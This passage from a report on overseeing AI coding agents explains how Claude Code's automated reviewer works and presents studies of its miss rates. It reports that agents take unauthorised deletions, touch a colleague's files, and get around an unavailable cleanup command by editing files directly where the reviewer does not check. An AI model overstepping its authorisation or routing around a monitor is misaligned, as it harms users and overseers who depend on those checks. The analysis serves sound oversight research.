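A plan cannot include what the agent has not found yet. "Remove temporary databases left by the test" sounds reasonable, and a reviewer would have no reason to think of the orders database. Passi and Singh also note that agents often change their plans as they work. A company could require new approval for every change, but that would restore many of the interruptions that plan review was supposed to avoid.

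More detailed instructions reduce the risk but take effort to write. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers debated how much of the method to give the agent in advance. An agent with too little guidance may misread the goal or ignore limits, but scientists lose much of the benefit of delegating if they have to spell out every step.

### What the user authorised

A reviewer can also ask whether the user gave permission for an action. This check would catch an agent that uses an access token it happened to find, even if the token works and nothing breaks. It would also catch the deletion of the orders database if the user had asked the agent to remove only what the test created. It would not catch the deletion if the user had named the wrong database.

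Strict limits can stop legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that predict which permissions a task needs and withhold the rest. Claude Haiku withheld at least one needed permission in 11% of tasks, and a smaller model trained for the purpose did so in 21%.

### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

Claude Code's automated reviewer considers both the possible damage and whether the user authorised the action. It does not use the agent's confidence. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, each action goes through the following steps:

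1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed in advance, unless the permission is so broad that it would let the agent run almost any code. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can usually review and reverse them.
2. A fast filter checks everything else. It is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
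3. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks at it again and reasons before deciding.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the run.

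The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something, and keeps malicious instructions hidden in a webpage from reaching the reviewer. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

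Under this design, a person sees a case only after the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the reviewer flags as dangerous. An action that the reviewer wrongly allows never counts towards the limit. Companies can add stricter rules. By August, Anthropic had also added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending private code to an outside service. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

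Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and second check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removed most of the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the second check prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one additional dangerous action. It is worth adding if a missed action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm, which usually leads only to another attempt. The fast filter alone might be better for actions that could destroy a company's data.

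The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that the reviewer was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully.

### A much higher miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found far more misses. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the level of risk or the permitted targets were not, and 81% of the unauthorised actions went ahead.

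Part of the problem was that 37% of actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the reviewer doesn't check. When the usual command for cleaning up files was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly. The reviewer missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it checked and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks. Miss rates for the same product vary greatly from one test to another.

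| Test of Claude Code's automated reviewer | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| Artificial attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer | 7% |
| Plainly dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, March | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, April | 81% |

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three programming agents. The reviewers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. None blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The figure for Claude Code is based on only 24 actions, and checking the same actions again gave miss rates of 42% and 67%.

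In most cases the reviewers lacked the information they needed. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent chose some that belonged to a colleague. The test's answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the request did not include this limit. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent's tools had returned.

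Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions missed, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Unauthorised actions missed, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
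| Authorised actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do. It also changed what the agents did. When they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. Stronger reviewing models did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. They did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

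The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Real users forget things and may not know that a colleague's files are in the same folder. Some errors remained even after the limits were clear. In one set of checks, Codex rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A company that combines several reasons for review must therefore decide whether low risk can make up for missing permission.

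### Harm in real use

Anthropic also compared automated and manual review in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. It rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

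This comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people who used it had chosen it, and they may have differed from other users in skill or in the work they did. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who switches to manual checks when working on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more can go wrong in them.

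The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then occur in about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. A fair test would assign sessions to the two modes at random and look for harm in all of them.

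Other companies have published even less about harm. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer for the programming tool Cursor. The reviewer is stricter when more is at stake and can open a script to see what it does. It blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures show that the reviewer rarely disturbs people, but they don't measure how often it lets something dangerous through.

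### Should a person approve everything?

Anthropic argued in February that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wanted them to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and step in when necessary. The low catch rates for routine prompts support this view. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents need less attention, and Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But the argument is much weaker against requiring approval for a few irreversible actions, since that would add little friction.

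Passi and Singh, writing for Data & Society, object to making the user responsible for safety at all. They point to OpenAI's assurance to users of its agent that "you're always in control". A user who cannot follow what an agent is doing has little control, but may still get the blame when it fails. They want the companies that build agents to make results easy to trace back to the steps that produced them. They want organisations that use agents to decide in advance who can stop them or withdraw their access, to give those people enough time and training, and to adopt an agent only if they will have access to the records of any incident.

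This would improve any of the methods above. For instance, someone would have to label the orders database as live, and the user who launched the agent probably can't do that.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and argue against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. After reviewing products and research, they compared how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and that an agent free to run any code could override human control altogether. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

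Their analysis lists ways autonomy could cause harm but does not measure how often it does. They also accept that some benefits grow with autonomy, so the conclusion depends on how one weighs those benefits against the risks, and on what counts as a limit. An agent such as Claude Code can write and run code, but by their definition it would not be fully autonomous if it could not leave a restricted environment or approve its own access. The argument best supports limits that the agent cannot remove, because a confidence threshold gives no protection if the agent can edit it.

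### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, but for most remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

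These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates, according to the law firm VdA, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Even then, many agents will probably fall outside Article 14, because an agent that tidies up databases or pays household bills is not usually high-risk under the Act.

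Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, deals with agents directly but is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access and to decide where a person must give approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. A company that followed this advice would have a person approve the deletion of the orders database, even if the agent was 99% sure that nobody needed it.
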